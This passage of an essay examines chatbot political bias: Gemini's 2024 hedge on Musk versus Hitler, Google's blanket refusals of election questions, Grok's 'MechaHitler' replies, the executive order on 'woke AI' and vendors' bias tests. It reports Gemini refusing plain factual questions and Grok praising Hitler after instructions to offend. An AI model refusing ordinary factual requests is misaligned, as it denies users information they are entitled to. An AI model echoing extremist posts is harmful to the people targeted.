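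The pair is also badly matched. Obama is a former president, and people have long argued over comparisons of presidents with Hitler, so Gemini may have had more examples to imitate there than it had for a businessman's memes. Other screenshots favour general caution as the explanation, though people selected these for posting too. When Ajit Pai asked how he compared with Hitler, Gemini was, by Mowshowitz's account, equally unsure about all the other chairs of the Federal Communications Commission, who have come from both parties. It also hedged on whether telling the truth is right or wrong, a question with no obvious political side.

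A paired-prompt test would deal with most of these problems. The tester writes one question, changes only the name, and asks the chatbot each version many times, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier replies can't influence later ones. Someone who doesn't know which name was in the question then marks each reply as a hedge or a verdict. If the chatbot hedged about half the time for both names, 100 tries per name would rarely produce a gap of more than 14 percentage points by chance, so a gap like the one in the bottom row of the table would be unmistakable.

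One pair of names would still not be enough, because Musk might be a special case for reasons unrelated to politics. The test needs dozens of people from each side, matched for fame and divisiveness, and several wordings of the question. Google acknowledges that Gemini sometimes answers a question about one side of an issue and not the other, and says this may "give the impression that Gemini is biased". Repeating the test many times with many pairs would show whether Gemini is actually biased.

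Nobody seems to have run such a test on the February 2024 version of Gemini, and outsiders can't do so now that Google has changed it. Even if a perfect test had shown that Gemini hedged more about conservatives, Albergotti could still have called that an accident, and Thompson could have called it a product of Google's culture. Deciding between them would require internal records, such as the instructions Google gave its raters.

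### Could a chatbot give considerations without verdicts?

Mowshowitz called the Musk question a "gotcha" but still condemned the answer. He understood why a company would want its chatbot to hedge, since a firm answer can also cause outrage. He suggested that the model should say bluntly that it is not its role to compare people or to judge what is good or bad, and then offer relevant considerations. It should do this every time, he argued, "no matter how stupid the question".

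This policy would have been better than what Gemini did. If it were applied uniformly, nobody could infer anything from the absence of a verdict, and the contrast between Musk and Obama would disappear. But the chatbot would also have to decline to say that genocide is wrong, which is a serious drawback. Choosing which considerations to list also takes judgment, and a list for each side can create a false balance even without a closing sentence about complexity. The policy can't cover plain matters of fact, such as whether Hamas committed rape on 7 October, and people will argue about which questions are factual. Because a chatbot picks its words partly at random, it will sometimes break any uniform rule, and users will post the exceptions.

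Google did the opposite, and within days Gemini was rejecting the comparison of Musk with Hitler as offensive. Mowshowitz immediately saw a problem with this. Each easy comparison that a chatbot answers clearly makes its later hedges harder to defend as neutral. If it firmly denies that Musk is comparable to Hitler but then calls a comparison between a living politician and some lesser dictator "complex", readers will reasonably take that to mean the two are close.

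This is difficult for a company that wants to offend nobody, but it is a poor reason to hedge on easy questions. People also decide when to hedge in ordinary conversation, and their hedges are useful to listeners because they don't hedge about everything. The developer does have to take responsibility for which questions its model hedges on.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes using surveys to find the neutral answer. Surveyors ask people on each side of an issue whether an answer fairly represents their view, then choose the answer whose lowest approval from any side is highest. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of Musk's admirers and 50% of his detractors accept "not possible to say", while 98% and 90% accept that Hitler did far more harm. The hedge scores 20% and the verdict against Hitler scores 90%, so the verdict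 is the neutral answer. Someone must still decide who counts as a side, which matters a good deal in a question about Hitler.

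## Rules and tests for politically even-handed chatbots, 2024 to 2026

Google had Gemini decline to answer questions on some of the subjects that worried the company most in 2024. This was blunter than Mowshowitz's rule that a chatbot should discuss every comparison without judging any, and Google never adopted that rule.

### Refusing whole subjects

A dispute over Gemini's answers about Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, began in the same week as the Musk answer. Asked whether Modi was a fascist, Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way, but it referred a user who asked the same about Donald Trump to Google's search engine. An Indian minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, accused Google of breaking India's internet rules. Gemini soon began giving such questions the stock reply that it was "still learning how to answer this question", and users reported getting the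 same reply to basic questions about Palestine. On 12 March 2024, weeks before India's general election, Google announced that it was restricting the election questions Gemini would answer.

A blanket refusal avoids false balance, because a chatbot that makes no claim about a subject can't misstate where the evidence points. It is also fair to all parties if it applies to all of them, but Gemini's refusals did not, as its replies on Modi and Trump showed. Blanket refusals also withhold plain facts. A ban on election topics stops a chatbot from answering "who should I vote for?", which is defensible, but it also blocks "when do the polls close?", and refusing to answer that helps nobody. When TechCrunch tried Gemini in March 2025, it would not reliably name the sitting American president and vice president.

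Google had some reason to be careful. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a study in which Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. (The study's headline figure, a 90% failure rate on elections, sounds worse than it is, because an answer could fail on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.)

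That May 2026 study also suggests that Google has loosened the election ban, since the researchers graded Gemini alongside its rivals. It is less clear which topics the app still refuses in late 2026, because many researchers test Gemini through its API, which lets programmers send questions straight to the model, and Google can block questions in the app that the model would answer. Gemini has remained reluctant to take sides. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes giving political quizzes to seven chatbots. The researchers could easily get around the safeguards of all but Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

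### Grok and the opposite failure

Musk's company xAI took the opposite approach with its chatbot, Grok, giving it a written instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July 2025, a user on X asked Grok which twentieth-century figure would best deal with a post that seemed to celebrate the deaths of children in floods in Texas, and Grok named Hitler. In other replies it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction.

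Four days later xAI apologised and blamed different instructions. It said a software change had brought old ones back into use on Grok's X account for about 16 hours. They included a line saying that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and directions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. After experiments to identify the harmful lines, xAI concluded that these had led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its values, and so to echo extremist posts. The company said the underlying model was not at fault. That explanation was convenient for xAI and is only partly convincing, because a model with firmer tuning might have ignored the same instructions.

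None of the lines that xAI blamed mentioned Hitler, and whoever wrote them presumably only wanted a livelier chatbot. But an instruction like "don't be afraid to offend" applies to every conversation, including those that call for caution. Because it doesn't distinguish clear questions from unclear ones, xAI had reduced the penalties described earlier for every verdict, whether true or false.

In a milder example from October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races and told them not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. Local politics made only some difference, as GPT still picked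 the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. The models searched the web and used different sites, which may explain part of the split. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Convovo did not test Gemini, but the result suggests that hedging on contested questions can hide a slant, and that telling a model to stop hedging will reveal it.

### What the executive order requires

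President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's praise of Hitler. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), he gave three examples of AI failures without naming any company. One model, asked for pictures of popes, Vikings or America's founders, had shown people of the wrong race or sex. Another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it did so for other races. In the third case, a model had answered that nobody should misgender another person, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

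All three match complaints about Gemini from February 2024, so "another" model was probably the same one. The three do not include the Musk answer or the answer on Hamas, although JD Vance, who had signed the senators' letter about both, was by then vice president. Trump also did not mention Grok's praise of Hitler. The wider controversy over Gemini clearly contributed to the order, but nothing in the text shows that the Musk answer caused it.

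The order covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market, so the order doesn't restrict what Google offers the public. Agencies may buy only models whose developers followed two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must be truthful when a user asks for factual information or analysis. It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".
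- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The second principle is partly a duty of disclosure, because the order lets a vendor disclose such judgments by publishing the model's standing instructions or similar documents.

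Gemini's reply to the Musk question would fail the truth-seeking principle. Gemini said it was "not possible to say" whether Musk's memes or Hitler did more harm, though the information is neither incomplete nor contradictory. Hitler did more harm by every sane measure, so a vendor's lawyer would have a weak case in arguing that "negatively impacted society more" asks for a value judgment and that the principle covers only facts and analysis.

 

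The neutrality principle is harder to apply to Gemini's reply, because it forbids only judgments that developers build in intentionally, and nobody has shown that Google intended this one. An answer that Hitler did more harm would satisfy both principles.

### From the order to the contracts

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into purchasing rules on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the deadline Trump had set. The budget office repeated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI". It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles.

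Every vendor must supply a usage policy, a summary document about the model, guides for users and a channel for complaints. A buyer could read all of these without learning that a model hedges too much. An agency that wants more may ask for the results of bias tests, such as prompt pairs on political topics, and for scores on "ambiguous versus straightforward questions". Those scores are the part of the guidance most relevant to the fault in the Musk answer, since a good model should hedge only on the ambiguous ones. But agencies don't have to ask for any of these results, the budget office set no pass mark, and vendors report their own scores. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

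The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, published a draft contract clause for AI on 6 March 2026, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a revised draft, and the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the points in dispute, Will (2026) reported in August in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

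The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says formal rulemaking will follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) found that the agency had removed most mentions of the principles and the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that respond factually. The GSA kept the right to test models for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend them at any time.

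The Pentagon adopted a stricter approach the day after the GSA clause took effect. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that John Tenaglia, who directs the Pentagon's contracting policy, told buyers that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and sent them template contract language. The two approaches differ little on the Musk question because both still require factual answers. However, a vendor selling under the GSA clause could defend a bad answer by showing that it had made a reasonable effort to prevent it.

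### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. OpenAI used one of its own models, GPT-5 thinking, to grade the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The grader penalizes five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side where several legitimate views exist, and refusing a political question without a valid reason.

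OpenAI tested only its own models. Two older ones scored 0.107 and 0.138 for political bias, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most of those replies had nothing to do with politics.

Gemini's reply to the Musk question would probably have scored well on OpenAI's test. It dismissed nobody's view, offered no opinion, mentioned both sides and did not refuse to answer. OpenAI penalizes a model for leaving out a legitimate view but not for treating a baseless one as legitimate.

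A month later Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a larger test that included rival models. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) covers 150 topics with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as for persuasive essays on opposite sides of a dispute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness at 97%, ahead of Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%). Anthropic's use of its own model as the grader invites suspicion, though two competitors finished above Claude and Anthropic called the gaps among the top four very small. Anthropic ran Gemini without any standing instructions, so the score applies to the model and not to Google's app.

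Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* has a grader judge whether the first reply is better, the second is better, or the two are "similarly helpful", and only the last outcome counts as even-handed. Two equally empty replies are similarly helpful, so a chatbot that told everyone the matter was complex could get a high score. This is one reason to look at the separate score for refusals. Scores also depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one reply merely acknowledged that the issue was complex.

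Anthropic also scores replies from 1 to 5 on how much they acknowledge opposing views. It counts a 4 or 5 as acknowledging opposing perspectives and treats a higher percentage of such replies as a sign that a model considers counterarguments. But a 5 means that the reply hedges so much that a reader can hardly find a position in it, which fairly describes Gemini's answer about Musk. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest percentage, at 46%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not among the top four models, all of which had at least 31%, so it was no longer an unusually heavy hedger, at least on these tasks.

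Anthropic says it wants Claude to offer several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and to stay accurate on any topic. That is the right distinction. But its test consists of politically contentious topics, so it can't show whether a model gives a plain answer when a consensus exists. Hoffmann and colleagues also left questions with a consensus answer out of their training data.

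### Newer results for Gemini

The *Washington Post* ran a simpler test in June 2026. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, drew its questions from more than two dozen that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written on hot-button issues. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both left-leaning and right-leaning arguments in 93% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments once. The *Post* limited answers to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. That limit leaves little room for a second side and may have exaggerated the differences.

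Giving both sides is reasonable on a hot-button issue, so Gemini's 93% is a good result for the questions asked, though it would be a bad result for questions like the one about Musk. Even so, developers now have a reason to seek a high score. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) promotes a model for businesses as the "most even-handed" in its comparison because it presented both sides on 80% of the *Post*'s questions.

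A much larger study reached a different conclusion about GPT. Before the Swedish election of 2026, researchers led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden gave six models, including Gemini, 77 writing tasks on 107 political issues. The models produced just over 148,000 texts, about three for each combination of model, task and issue. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral, then compared the results with the parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that no party benefited, that GPT was mostly neutral, and that only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. Both findings about GPT can be right, because the models in the Swedish study had room to write at length, and a position in the middle of Swedish politics may count as left-leaning in America.

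To catch false balance, testers have to include questions with clear answers. On a test with 50 contested questions and 50 clear ones, a chatbot that always gives both sides would score 100% on the contested half and 0% on the clear half, so a test with only contested questions would miss the problem. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) comes closer to such a mixed test. Working with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, NPR's reporters wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, for which "there are competing narratives" would be a wrong answer. They found that chatbots including Gemini generally did well.

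Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who studies whether users perceive chatbots as slanted, plans to test questions on which the facts are settled. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that people might perceive even an "I'll just tell you facts" tone as bias. If so, a developer that trains its model to please users of every party could end up teaching it to hedge on facts.

All these tests concern policies, candidates and news, so they don't show how a current Gemini model would answer the Musk question. Even a good answer to that exact question would now prove little, because Google has very probably corrected Gemini's response to it. New comparisons that are just as lopsided would be a better check.
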